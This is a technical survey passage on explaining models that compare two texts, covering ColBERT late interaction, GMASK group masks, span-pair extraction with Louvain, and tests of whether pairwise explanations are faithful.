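Researchers still use optimal transport to align longer passages. *Measuring What is Repeated and Novel in Earnings Disclosures Using Optimal Transport* (2026) uses it to separate the paragraphs that two company disclosures share from those that appear in only one.

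### Training the matches to mark evidence

ColBERT learns its matches in order to rank documents, so the matched words may not be the ones a reader would cite as evidence. Jarolím and Fajčík (2026), in *FGR-ColBERT*, added a second use of the table that scores each document token by its best match in the query:

$$p_j = \sigma\big(\max_i \; \hat q_i \cdot \hat d_j\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability, and the hats indicate vectors that have passed through a small extra network. The model's training labels came from Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter language model from 2024, which marked the relevant parts of documents in MS MARCO, a large web search dataset. The model learned to reproduce these marks while learning to rank documents as a joint encoder does.

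Three people marked the relevant parts of 140 documents. FGR-ColBERT's F1 score against their marks was 64.5, compared with 51.7 for ordinary ColBERT and 62.8 for Gemma 2 itself. Jarolím and Fajčík caution that the lead over Gemma may be due to chance. The share of queries with a relevant document among the first 50 results fell from 98% to 97.1%. Retrieval took about 12% longer, and the stored index did not grow.

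These F1 scores measure plausibility. The marks come from the transformed vectors, while the ranking uses the original ones, so a word can receive a high mark without contributing to the document's rank. FGR-ColBERT also learned to mark words using only relevant documents as training examples. Jarolím and Fajčík acknowledge that it tends to mark something in every document, so a marked phrase does not prove that the document answers the query.

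### Matching vectors and matching words

*Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer* (2022) argues that late interaction is transparent because one can trace each part of the score to readable words. This is true only if each vector represents its own word, but every layer of the encoder mixes in information from the rest of the text before the model compares the vectors. Opitz and colleagues therefore warn that an alignment of token vectors is not an alignment of input tokens.

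In the formula of Qian and colleagues, an ordinary dual encoder that represents each text by its start marker's vector has a single aligned pair, the two start markers. This pair accounts for the whole score exactly but doesn't show which words contributed to it. An exact breakdown of the score is therefore not enough, and the usefulness of a late-interaction table depends on how much information each vector retains about its own word.

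In *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020) found that some query words often match different words in the documents. In the query "the symptoms of shingles", the vector for "of" mostly matched "shingles". In "when did family feud come out", which asks about a television show, 97% of the matches for "come" were with words that aren't in the query, including "july", "released" and "landing". A table that pairs "of" with "shingles" reports the calculation correctly but would mislead anyone who took it as a match between the words themselves.

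ColBERT's vectors for a rare word pointed in nearly the same direction in every text, and the correlation between a word's rarity and this consistency was 0.77. ColBERT also relied more on exact matches for rare words. In a query about the causes of left ventricular hypertrophy, an exact match made a large difference for "hypertrophy" and almost none for "of". Matches between names and technical terms are therefore safer to read literally than matches between common words.

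Some matches involve no query word. The original ColBERT pads each query to 32 tokens with mask tokens, and each mask token adds its best match to the score. For the query "cheap computer", most of the score would come from mask tokens. Khattab and Zaharia found that the padding improved the rankings, so an explanation can't simply leave it out.

In *ColBERT-Zero*, Chaffin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2026) note that newer models built on ModernBERT don't use this padding. But their own model puts a short label such as "search_query:" before each text, and it ranked documents better with the label than without it. They suspect that the label's tokens store information about the whole text, as the mask tokens did.

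*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training can make the vectors more dependent on context. It compares models that judge whether two passages have the same authors. The models started from the same encoder and were trained with the same data and objective, but one averaged its token vectors and another used late interaction. The averaging model found a matching passage within its first 20 results 12.1% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the late-interaction model.

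To find the layers responsible, Kulumba and colleagues ran each model on a passage by the wrong authors and replaced one layer's vectors with those from a passage by the right ones. Early in training, this restored the right answer in the late-interaction model mainly at layers 5 to 10, which they interpret as a reliance on simple word matches. Later in training, the effect disappeared at those layers, and the important layers were near the top. In the finished models, the replacement restored the right answer from layer 16 with late interaction and from layer 10 with averaging. Higher layers generally carry more context, so the late-interaction model's vectors may be less word-like than the averaging model's, even though its table is more readable.

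The layer results call for caution because they come from 148 sets of passages and a single encoder. Also, replacing all the vectors at any layer should completely restore the right passage's output, because the later layers depend only on those vectors. The differences between layers must therefore come from some other detail of the procedure. The accuracy gap doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't measure how contextual the vectors are.

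One can check a particular match by deleting a word from the text and encoding the text again. In the invented example, removing only the vector for "PC" lowers the score from 1.7 to 1.3. If deleting the word itself lowers it to 1.0, the vector for "gaming" probably contained some of the meaning of "PC". Integrated Jacobians could in principle divide each match among the input words, because with the best matches held fixed, the score is a sum of dot products between separately encoded vectors.

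### Accuracy and storage

Late interaction is almost as accurate as a joint encoder and much faster. Khattab and Zaharia compared the two on MS MARCO, scoring each model by how near the top it ranked the first relevant passage, where 100 means always first. ColBERT, which uses late interaction, scored 34.9, and a joint BERT encoder trained with the same objective scored 36.0. ColBERT reranked 1,000 passages in 61 milliseconds, while the joint encoder took 10.7 seconds.

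Late interaction is often more accurate than using a single vector per text. *FLINT* (Handa, Arabzadeh and Zaharia, 2026) reports an average nDCG@10 of 53.4 on the BEIR search tasks for a token-level model and 44.9 for a single-vector model of the same size, though the single-vector model came from earlier work. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) argues that several vectors per text can express relations that one vector cannot, and reports results twice as good on its own benchmark, even after fine-tuning.

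Chaffin and colleagues' late-interaction model scored 55.4 on BEIR, compared with 52.9 for a single-vector model trained on the same main data. Late interaction may not explain the whole difference, because their model was also trained on a stronger reranker's scores and reached only 51.8 before that step. Another single-vector model, trained on better private data, scored 55.3.

The larger drawback is storage. ColBERT's index of 8.8 million passages took up 286 GiB at full size. Storing 24 numbers per token instead of 128, at half the precision, reduced this to 27 GiB and lowered the ranking score by one point. *ColBERTv2* (Santhanam, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) instead stored each vector as the nearest of a set of typical vectors plus a coarse correction, which made the index 6 to 10 times smaller than ColBERT's 16-bit version. For comparison, storing one uncompressed vector of 768 numbers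 per passage would take about 25 GiB.

This kind of compression still keeps one vector per token, but some newer methods save space by using fewer vectors. FLINT (Handa and colleagues) summarises every text in 32 vectors, each of which draws on all the tokens. Its index is 5.3 to 9.3 times smaller than that of token-level models, and it scores 53.0 on BEIR, almost as high as the token-level model. Its score is still an exact sum of best matches, but the matched vectors no longer belong to particular words, so the table is no longer useful as an explanation.

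Explaining an ordinary dual encoder doesn't require a larger index, but integrated Jacobians take tens of thousands of gradients for each pair of texts, and the exact version also requires fine-tuning that lowers accuracy. For a search service that must show matches with every result, late interaction takes less computation. If a dual encoder is already in use and only a few of its predictions need explaining, keeping it makes more sense than training a new model and encoding the whole collection again.

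## Grouping words and phrases across the two texts

A late-interaction model uses only a few entries of its similarity table, so its explanation is short. The other methods for scoring pairs return a full matrix, with one score for every cross-text pair. The guitar and banjo sentences have 56 such pairs, but two 22-word sentences, the average length in the paraphrase dataset MRPC, have 484. That many scores take time to calculate and are hard to read even when they are correct.

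A pair of words can also be too small a unit. Sun gives the example of a fact-checking claim about the Rodney King riots, where a matrix might highlight "USA" together with "California". The phrases "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County" explain the match better, but a matrix spreads this match over 21 entries.

Sun and colleagues measured how scattered such scores are by dividing each of the top scores by their sum and calculating the entropy of the resulting shares. Entropy is highest when all shares are equal. Three equal scores have an entropy of 1.10, while three scores with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64. Word pairs had higher entropy than single words or phrase pairs, and often higher than a random baseline. The comparison somewhat favours phrase pairs, because it included only as many scores of each kind as there were phrase pairs. It therefore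 covered every phrase pair, from strongest to weakest, but only the top of a much longer list of word pairs, where scores are naturally closer together.

There are two main ways to shorten an explanation. Chen and colleagues group words from anywhere in the two texts, while Ray Choudhury and colleagues look for pairs of phrases, each made of consecutive words.

### Learning group masks

GMASK (group mask), a method by Chen and colleagues, sorts the words of both texts into a few groups and searches for one that alone preserves the model's prediction. It learns the membership $\phi_{ik}$, which is the probability that word $i$ belongs to group $k$, and the importance $\psi_k$, which is the probability that group $k$ is the one to keep. At the start, all groups are equally important and every word is equally likely to belong to each.

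To test its current values, the program draws a group $Z_i$ for every word and one group $G$ to keep. The mask of word $i$ is

$$W_i = \sum_{k=1}^{t} [Z_i = k]\,[G = k]$$

where $t$ is the number of groups and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A word keeps its vector only if its own group is the chosen one, and the vectors of all other words become zeros. Words in the same group therefore stay or disappear together.

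The program then runs the model on the masked pair $\tilde x$ and adjusts the memberships and importances to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid \tilde x) \;-\; \gamma_1\big(H(Z^A) + H(Z^B)\big) \;+\; \gamma_2 H(G)$$

The first term is small when the model still gives its original label $y$ a high probability. $H$ is entropy, $Z^A$ and $Z^B$ are the average memberships of the words in each text, and $\gamma_1 = 10$ and $\gamma_2 = 1$ are the term weights. The membership term rewards spreading each text's words evenly over the groups, so that every group contains words from both texts. The importance term rewards concentrating importance on one or a few groups.

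Drawing a group is a jump from one choice to another, so it has no gradient to learn from. Gumbel-softmax, a standard technique, replaces the draw with a smooth approximation:

$$z_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log \phi_k + s_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big((\log \phi_l + s_l)/\tau\big)} \qquad\qquad s_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$$

Here $u_k$ is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each draw, and $\tau$ is the temperature. At a low temperature, one value is usually close to 1 and the others are close to 0, almost as in a real draw, but the values still change smoothly with $\phi$. Because single draws are noisy, the program samples 100 to 1,000 masks and trains for up to 100 rounds.

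To shorten the search, Chen and colleagues first run IMASK, the single-word method from the earlier comparison, and give GMASK only the ten words that IMASK ranks highest. The number of groups equals the number of selected words from whichever text has fewer, so six words from one text and four from the other make four groups. This rule fails when nearly all the words come from one text. With nine from one and one from the other, there is only one group, and every word in it scores 1.

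The final score of a word is a sum over the groups:

$$\theta_i = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \phi_{ik}\,\psi_k$$

Suppose two groups have importances of 0.8 and 0.2. A word with memberships of 0.9 and 0.1 scores $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, and one with those memberships reversed scores $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$. The score is the probability that the word is kept in a random draw. It can't be negative, so it can't show that a word counted against the label. The scores also don't add up to the prediction.

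In the running example, "electric", "guitar" and "banjo" belong mainly to the important groups, while "man" and "a" belong to the unimportant ones. For the two questions about vikings, GMASK's top four words included both "horned" and "horns".

### Results on two models

Chen and colleagues tested GMASK in 2021 on BERT and on the small attention network from the earlier comparison, using one inference dataset and three paraphrase datasets. The table compares GMASK with the best of four single-word methods (LIME, L2X, IBA and IMASK) in each case. The removal score measures how far the predicted label's probability falls when the most important words are removed. The degradation score compares removing the most important words first with removing the least important first. Higher scores are better on both measures.

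| Model and dataset | Removal, GMASK | Removal, best other | Degradation, GMASK | Degradation, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network, e-SNLI | 0.361 | 0.354 (IBA) | 0.620 | 0.502 (LIME) |
| Attention network, Quora | 0.142 | 0.140 (IMASK) | 0.178 | 0.152 (IMASK) |
| Attention network, QQP | 0.095 | 0.104 (IBA) | 0.238 | 0.214 (IMASK) |
| Attention network, MRPC | 0.091 | 0.109 (IBA) | 2.790 | 2.775 (IBA) |
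| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.319 | 0.310 (L2X) | 0.576 | 0.369 (IMASK) |
| BERT, Quora | 0.309 | 0.232 (IMASK) | 0.726 | 0.303 (IMASK) |
| BERT, QQP | 0.181 | 0.144 (IBA) | 0.707 | 0.176 (IBA) |
| BERT, MRPC | 0.200 | 0.130 (IMASK) | 0.533 | 0.251 (IMASK) |

GMASK had the best degradation score in all eight cases. On removal, only IBA scored better, in the two cases mentioned earlier. GMASK's lead was clear for BERT on the paraphrase datasets, but most of the differences were small for the attention network.

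The attention network's degradation scores on MRPC are hard to interpret. The scale sets the model's probability for the full pair to 1 and its probability for an empty pair to 0, so an average gap of 2.79 between the two removal orders is far outside the expected range. The network probably gave full and empty pairs similar probabilities, so dividing by the small difference between them inflated the scores.

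Given only the four words GMASK ranked highest, BERT repeated its original prediction for about 80% of the pairs on every dataset except MRPC. The attention network repeated its predictions on MRPC extremely often, whichever method chose the words. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy of 68.3%. But the test compares the network's new prediction with its original one, not with the correct label, so low accuracy alone doesn't explain the result. The network may give most MRPC pairs the same label whatever words remain.

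### Do the groups reflect the model?

All three tests rank single words. A different grouping that led to the same ranking would get the same result, so the tests don't evaluate the groups themselves. A word's final score doesn't show which groups it belongs to either. With three groups of importance 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a word that belongs entirely to the middle group scores 0.3, and so does a word that belongs 40% to the first group and 60% to the last.

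GMASK starts from IMASK's ten best words and then optimises a second time, so its lead over IMASK may come from the extra round rather than from grouping. Running a second round of single-word masks on the same ten words would show how much of the gain comes from the extra round.

The membership term is a bigger concern, because it pushes every group to contain words from both texts whatever the model does. Suppose there are two groups and the model ignores the premise. Assigning all the premise words to the unimportant group would lower their entropy from 0.69 to 0, which adds 6.9 to the loss. Letting the probability of the original label fall from 1 to 0.01 would add only 4.6. The loss therefore favours putting some premise words in the important group, even if that makes the original label less probable.

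If the spread is perfectly even, the average word score in each text is $1/t$, because each group contributes $1/t$ of its importance and the importances add up to 1. In the example above, 0.74 and 0.26 average to 0.5. The average would be the same for a model that compares the texts and for one that uses only the hypothesis. The loss requires this balance between the texts, so the balance isn't evidence about the model. The requirement also helps explain why GMASK highlighted both "guitar" and "banjo" when other methods favoured one sentence.

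Within these limits, the groups can contain information that word scores lack. Suppose Model 1 from the four-word example, $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$, keeps its label as long as one of the two matches is present. The groups $\{a_1, b_1\}$ and $\{a_2, b_2\}$ each preserve the label, whereas $\{a_1, b_2\}$ and $\{a_2, b_1\}$ do not. The reverse is true for Model 2, so the group memberships could distinguish the two models. But the importance term then favours one group over the other, so one match would get high scores and the other low ones, although both contribute equally. Which match scored higher would depend on the random draws.

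One could test the groups directly by calculating mixed differences. If the groups reflect the model, two words from different texts should interact more strongly when they are in the same group than when they are in different groups.

Chen and colleagues argue that grouping saves computation, because the computation needed to score all pairs grows with the square of the number of words, while GMASK learns only about $nt$ numbers for $n$ words and $t$ groups. This advantage matters little after the preselection. If the ten words are five from each text, GMASK learns 50 memberships and 5 importances, but there are only 25 cross-text pairs. Computing one mixed difference per pair would take 36 runs of the model, though averaging over contexts would take more. On BERT, GMASK took about 43 seconds per pair of sentences, compared with 13 to 14 for LIME and about 3 for IBA, all on an older graphics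 processor.

The preselection can also remove the words a user wants to see. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) considers GMASK for models that judge translations, where a group could link one source word to the several words that translate it. But preselection would probably keep the correctly translated words and drop the translation errors, which someone checking a translation needs to find.

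### Finding span pairs

GMASK can group words from anywhere in the two texts, so its groups need not form readable phrases. Ray Choudhury and colleagues proposed a way to find span pairs, each made up of an unbroken phrase from one text and an unbroken phrase from the other. It treats the words as points in a network and takes four steps:

1. Link every word of one text to every word of the other, using attention weights from the model's last layer as the strengths of the links. Words of the same text have no links to each other.
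2. Choose one attention head to supply the weights.
3. Divide the network into communities, which are sets of words with strong links inside and weak links to the rest.
4. Turn each community into phrases, pair the phrases across the texts and rank the pairs.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues use a single head because different heads capture different relations, which averaging would blur. To find the most important head, they start from the vector $c$ that the classifier reads, the final vector of the start marker. They cut this vector into as many pieces $c_j$ as there are heads, and do the same with the classifier's weights $w$ for the predicted label, so that the label's score becomes $\sum_j w_j \cdot c_j$. They then choose the head with the largest value of

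$$\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(c_{ji})\,w_{ji}$$

An alternative, Scalar Mix, freezes the encoder and trains a new classifier on a weighted sum of the pieces. The piece with the largest learned weight determines the head.

Both procedures assume that each piece of the vector comes from one head. In BERT, the rest of the layer mixes the heads' outputs before producing the final vector, so the pieces don't correspond to individual heads.

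Using the last layer causes a more serious problem. In that layer, attention between "guitar" and "banjo" changes only the final vectors of those two words. The classifier uses neither vector, so setting these attention weights to zero would not change the prediction. The weights may still resemble matches that the model made in earlier layers. The other steps don't depend on the choice of layer, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that any method that scores word pairs can supply the links.

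The third step uses Louvain community detection, an algorithm designed for large networks. It looks for communities with more internal links than chance would produce, measured by the modularity

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{w_c}{m} - \Big(\frac{d_c}{2m}\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $w_c$ is the total strength of the links inside community $c$, $d_c$ adds up the link strengths of each of its words, and $m$ is the strength of all links together. (This is the version for links without a direction. Attention has a direction, so Ray Choudhury and colleagues count incoming and outgoing links separately.) Suppose four words have these invented link strengths:

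| | banjo | floor |
|---|---|---|
| guitar | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| stage | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Grouping "guitar" with "banjo" and "stage" with "floor" places 0.7 of the total link strength of 1 inside the communities. The links of "guitar" and "banjo" add up to 1.1 and those of "stage" and "floor" to 0.9, so $Q = 0.7 - 0.55^2 - 0.45^2 = 0.195$. The opposite grouping gives −0.205, and putting all four words in one community gives 0. Louvain starts with each word in its own community, moves words into neighbouring communities whenever this raises $Q$, and stops when no move raises it further.

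In the fourth step, words from the same community that are next to each other in a text form a phrase. If a community contains "electric", "guitar" and "stage" from one text and "banjo" and "floor" from the other, the phrases are "electric guitar" and "stage" in the first text and "banjo" and "floor" in the second. The method lists all four combinations, including "stage" with "banjo", and scores each by adding the links between its words. Each word belongs to only one community, so if a word matches two distant phrases, the list may contain only one of the matches.

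Adding up the links favours long phrases, so later versions of the method, including those of Sun and colleagues and *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024), average them instead. Suppose "guitar" and "banjo" have a link of 0.4, and "electric" and "banjo" have a link of 0.1. Pairing "electric guitar" with "banjo" then gives a sum of 0.5 and an average of 0.25, so it ranks above "guitar" with "banjo" by the sum but below it by the average.

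### How good the span pairs are

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on six BERT-family models, using inference and fact-checking data. They compared its top three span pairs with two baselines. One paired random phrases, and the other paired a random phrase with a phrase from SpanEx, their dataset of span pairs that people marked.

Post-hoc accuracy, which measures how often the models repeat their predictions when given only the chosen phrases, was much higher for the extracted span pairs than for either baseline. The span pairs also did slightly better on sufficiency, which measures how well the chosen phrases alone preserve the label's probability. But both baselines did better on comprehensiveness. Removing the extracted phrases lowered the label's probability less than removing random ones, so the method often missed words that the models relied on. Ray Choudhury and colleagues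 describe the method's success as modest.

Their examples show similarly mixed results. For "A young family enjoys feeling ocean waves lap at their feet" and "A family is at the beach", the top span pair was "ocean waves" with "beach". When the hypothesis was that the family is out at a restaurant, the top pair was "feeling" with "is". In another example, the method matched "hand" with "together", which Ray Choudhury and colleagues count as an error. The premise said "hand in hand", so the match may have been sensible but included only part of the phrase.

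Changing the source of the links improved the results but didn't remove the weakness. Sun and colleagues applied Louvain to the three kinds of word-pair scores from their comparison, with two models and two datasets, for 12 cases in all. They masked the same number of words for every type of explanation. Unlike in the 2023 test, span pairs always beat the random baseline on comprehensiveness. But this baseline masked scattered random words instead of whole phrases, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Span pairs were never the most comprehensive type. Single words came first in seven cases and word pairs in the other five.

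On sufficiency, span pairs scored best in seven cases, but they did not clearly beat the random baseline on the fact-checking data. Sun and colleagues suggest that whole phrases preserve meaning but also include words that don't affect the prediction. They also say that Louvain itself may limit comprehensiveness, since the problem persisted with all three sources of links.

The method now also runs on chat models. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, used it in CLUE, a system that explains in writing why a model is unsure about a claim. They applied CLUE to open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, giving each model a claim and two pieces of evidence. CLUE builds a separate network for each pair of texts, so it can also find conflicts between the pieces of evidence. A second language model then labels each span pair as agreeing,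 disagreeing or unrelated, which the 2023 method couldn't do. Extracting and labeling the span pairs adds about two seconds per claim.

CLUE still takes its links from the last layer. A chat model predicts the first word of its answer from the last position in the prompt, so last-layer attention between the claim and the evidence can't affect that word, just as it can't affect BERT's classifier.

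In a manual check of 150 span pairs from health claims, 35 pairs still had at least one phrase that was cut short or meant little by itself, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D", or "is not". GPT-4o labeled the relation correctly in 129 of the 150 pairs. In 12 of its 21 errors, it labeled agreeing phrases as unrelated, typically because one phrase was incomplete. Thirteen of the 21 mislabeled pairs then appeared in the written explanations.

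Expanding each fragment to the nearest complete phrase would make the output easier to read, but it could add words that the model never matched. Highlighting the original words within the expanded phrase is safer.

For a new application, it makes sense to base the links on pair scores that depend on the prediction, such as averaged mixed differences or, for a dual encoder, BiLRP. Modularity assumes positive links, so negative scores need a separate network. Without one, the explanation will leave out words that count against the label.

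The strongest span pairs are also few enough to check with mixed differences that treat each phrase as one unit. Checking the top three takes at most ten model runs.

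## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Different methods can give different pair scores for the same prediction, so users need ways to check which scores to believe. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough. A sensible order is to start with the check that takes the fewest model runs, which catches calculation errors, and then test whether the explanation identifies the right words and pairs them correctly.

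### Do the scores add up?

If a method promises completeness, a wrong total points to a fault in the calculation.

A correct total is weak evidence that the individual scores are correct. For Model 1 from the four-word example, $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$, a matrix that assigns the scores to the wrong pairs, $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, also adds up to 2 and has the correct row and column totals. Random numbers can also be rescaled to give the correct total.

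A stricter test, sensitivity-n, requires the scores of any $n$ words to add up to the drop in output when those words are removed. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) points out that single-word scores can't always pass it. Suppose either of two words is enough to produce an output of 1. Removing one changes nothing, so each word must score 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the two scores must add up to 1.

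Adding a score for the pair resolves the contradiction. If each word has a score of 1 and the pair has a score of −1, removing one word takes away that word's score and the pair's, for a total of $1 - 1 = 0$. Removing both words takes away all three scores, for a total of $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

### Removing words and keeping words

Most published evaluations rank the words and then remove or keep the top ones. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for the full pair $x$, and let $R_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked words. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are

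$$\mathrm{comp}(k) = p(x) - p(x \setminus R_k) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{suff}(k) = p(x) - p(R_k)$$

In this form, a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency value. Sun and colleagues instead count how often the label changes or stays the same, so higher values are better on both measures. It is worth checking whether higher or lower is better in each paper before comparing results.

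The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the drop over several values of $k$:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[p(x) - p(x \setminus R_k)\big]$$

Chen and colleagues computed the removal scores for GMASK this way, with $K = 10$, but divided by $K+1$ instead of $K$, which lowers every method's score by the same factor.

Post-hoc accuracy is the share of $M$ examples in which the top $k$ words alone give the original label:

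$$\mathrm{acc}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big[\,y_k^{(m)} = y^{(m)}\,\big]$$

where $y^{(m)}$ is the label for the full pair, $y_k^{(m)}$ is the label for the top $k$ words, and the bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

The degradation score removes words in two orders, most important first ($S^M$) and least important first ($S^L$), and measures the area between the two curves:

$$S(\rho) = \frac{p(x_\rho) - p(x_\varnothing)}{p(x) - p(x_\varnothing)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{deg} = \int_0^1 \big[S^L(\rho) - S^M(\rho)\big]\, d\rho$$

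Here $x_\rho$ is the pair with a proportion $\rho$ of its words removed, and $x_\varnothing$ is the pair with all of them removed.

All of these measures depend on assumptions about the model:

- Comprehensiveness assumes that the model has no substitute for the removed words. If "stage" and "floor" are enough to keep the label, removing "guitar" and "banjo" changes nothing, even if the model used them.
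- Sufficiency and post-hoc accuracy assume that the model reacts sensibly to a few isolated words. Post-hoc accuracy also assumes that the label can change. A model that predicts contradiction for almost any fragment gives every explanation of a contradiction a nearly perfect score.
- AOPC assumes that the removal steps are informative. If $K$ covers a whole long document, most steps remove words that the model ignored, and Edin and colleagues suspect that this pulls all the scores towards the same value.
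- The degradation score assumes that full and empty pairs get clearly different probabilities. It also gives credit for ordering the unimportant words. On e-SNLI, LIME was poor at finding the words that mattered to the small attention network, but it ordered the unimportant ones correctly and came second to GMASK.

The measures also use only how the words rank by score, so scores of 0.51 and 0.49 count the same as 0.9 and 0.1. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that this puts its own method at a disadvantage. The method spreads its scores over many words, so a little noise can change their ranking.

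### Why removal misleads for pairs

When an explanation is made of word pairs, comprehensiveness can score a false pair higher than a true one. The table compares a true pair with a false one in Model 1, where each match is worth one point.

| Pair | Points lost when both words are removed | Points left when only they are kept |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $b_1$ (true) | 1 | 1 |
| $a_1$ and $b_2$ (false) | 2 | 0 |

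Removing the false pair destroys two matches, because each of its words belongs to a different match, while removing the true pair destroys only one. The false pair therefore ranks first on comprehensiveness, but the true pair ranks first on sufficiency because $a_1$ and $b_1$ still match when all the other words are removed.

This isn't a peculiarity of the example. For any model and any two words,

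$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus ij}) = \big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big] + \big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus j})\big] - \Delta_{ij}$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the mixed difference with all other words present. The drop from removing both words is the sum of their separate drops minus their interaction. Among pairs whose words matter equally on their own, the pair with the strongest positive interaction gets the lowest comprehensiveness.

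Even with a single match, removing words doesn't show which word interacts with which. In the invented guitar and banjo example, removing both instruments lowers the probability of contradiction by 0.6. Removing "guitar" and "stage" also lowers it by 0.6, because removing "guitar" is enough to cause the whole drop.

Testing several pairs at once can fail to show whether an explanation pairs the right words. Sun and colleagues reduce each explanation to a set of words and then remove those words. For Model 1, the two true pairs and the two false pairs contain the same four words, so they get the same score on every removal measure.

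### A test that depends on the partner

The mixed difference avoids this problem because it subtracts each word's separate effect. With the rest of Model 1's input present, it is $2 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 1$ for the true pair $a_1, b_1$ and $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$ for the false pair $a_1, b_2$.

One can test a whole explanation by calculating the average mixed difference of its top pairs, then swapping partners among those pairs and calculating it again. The swap keeps the words the same, so a difference between the averages can't come from one set having more important words. In Model 1, the average is 1 with the right partners and 0 after the swap.

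A second match can hide the one being tested. Suppose a model outputs 1 as long as at least one of the two matches is intact. While the other match is intact, the mixed difference for the tested match is $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$. Removing $a_2$ breaks the other match, so the difference becomes $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. Repeating the test with some of the other words removed therefore helps when the texts match in several places.

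The test can also be circular. Edin and colleagues mention the criticism that a removal metric is itself an attribution method, so a high score may only show that two methods are similar. If the pair scores were computed as mixed differences with mask tokens, a test that repeats this calculation will confirm them even if they are flawed. The test should then remove words in another way or replace them with other words.

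A broader test measures how well the scores predict the model's output when random words are removed. FIxLIP minimises the error in these predictions, and Baniecki and colleagues use that error to measure faithfulness. If each word of Model 1 has a 50% chance of being kept, the correct pair scores predict every output exactly. The best formula with only single-word scores has an average squared error of 0.125. Pair scores with the partners exchanged are less accurate than this formula, with an error of 0.25.

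The masks in this test should be different from those used to calculate the scores. They also shouldn't remove too few words, because the wrong partners cause an error only when exactly one word of each text is missing. If each word is kept with probability 0.9, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.03, which noise could easily hide.

Few published tests depend on the partner. Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues removed sets of words, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues removed sets of phrases. AREC's attention masks come closer because they block a match but leave its words in place. Baniecki and colleagues' insertion and deletion test also accounts for partners, because it selects patches and tokens by a total that includes their pair scores. However, they ran it on images and captions.

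Janizek and colleagues tested methods for ranking interactions on generated data with 10 independent features and a label that was the sum of 20 interactions, out of 45 possible pairs. They removed the interactions that a method ranked highest from the data, retrained the network and measured how much its error grew. For all five kinds of interaction they tried, the error grew fastest when they removed the interactions ranked highest by integrated Hessians.

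Retraining lets the network adapt to the altered data, so the larger error doesn't come from unfamiliar inputs. But as with the retrained rerankers, the result describes the task and not necessarily the original network. Running the test on a language model would also take a lot of compute, and it isn't obvious how to remove an interaction between two words from a body of text.

### Word budgets and baselines

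Explanations need to be compared using the same number of words. Three pairs of phrases may cover twelve words, while the top three single words cover three, and removing twelve words will usually affect the prediction more, whichever words they are. For each example, Sun and colleagues count the distinct words in the top phrase pairs, then take single words or word pairs from each of the other explanations until they reach the same number.

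Ray Choudhury and colleagues instead divide each score by the number of removed tokens, which assumes that the effect grows in proportion to length. If removing two words lowers the probability by 0.6, the score is 0.3 per word. Phrases that contain the same two words and six irrelevant ones score only 0.075. An equal budget also penalises padding, but it doesn't assume that the effect is proportional to length.

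Scores are easier to interpret next to a random baseline. Ray Choudhury and colleagues used random phrase pairs and half-random pairs that keep one human-marked phrase. Both had the same distribution of phrase lengths and numbers of pairs as the human-marked explanations. If only one text matters to the model, the half-random pairs may score as well as the full explanation.

However, even these baselines can mislead when measuring comprehensiveness. In Model 1, removing a random cross-text pair, or $a_1$ with a random partner, lowers the score by 1.5 points on average, while removing a true pair lowers it by only 1. Keeping either kind of random pair preserves 0.5 points on average, while keeping a true pair preserves 1. The phrase pairs that Ray Choudhury and colleagues extracted showed the same pattern.

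This makes a lower comprehensiveness score than random phrases poor evidence that the partners were wrong, though it doesn't prove that the extracted pairs were right. A better baseline would keep the phrases in the explanation and exchange their partners.

### Unnatural inputs

Removing words can also change the output just because the remaining text is unlike anything in the model's training data. Edin and colleagues distinguish this problem from the complaint that the text looks like nonsense to people, which matters less if the aim is to learn what the model does. When the explanation is short, unfamiliar text is a bigger problem for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. Keeping only "guitar" and "banjo" deletes 13 of the 15 words, while removing them deletes two.

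Archipelago, an interaction method, masks everything except the few tokens under study. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) objects that the result can be meaningless for a task as complex as question answering. The alternative is to make realistic edits and check whether the explanation predicts their effect.

Pairs of texts allow a simple version that keeps every sentence fluent, which is to swap the suspected partners. With invented probabilities, the running example might give:

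| Instrument in first text | Instrument in second text | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| guitar | banjo | 0.9 |
| banjo | banjo | 0.3 |
| guitar | guitar | 0.3 |
| banjo | guitar | 0.9 |

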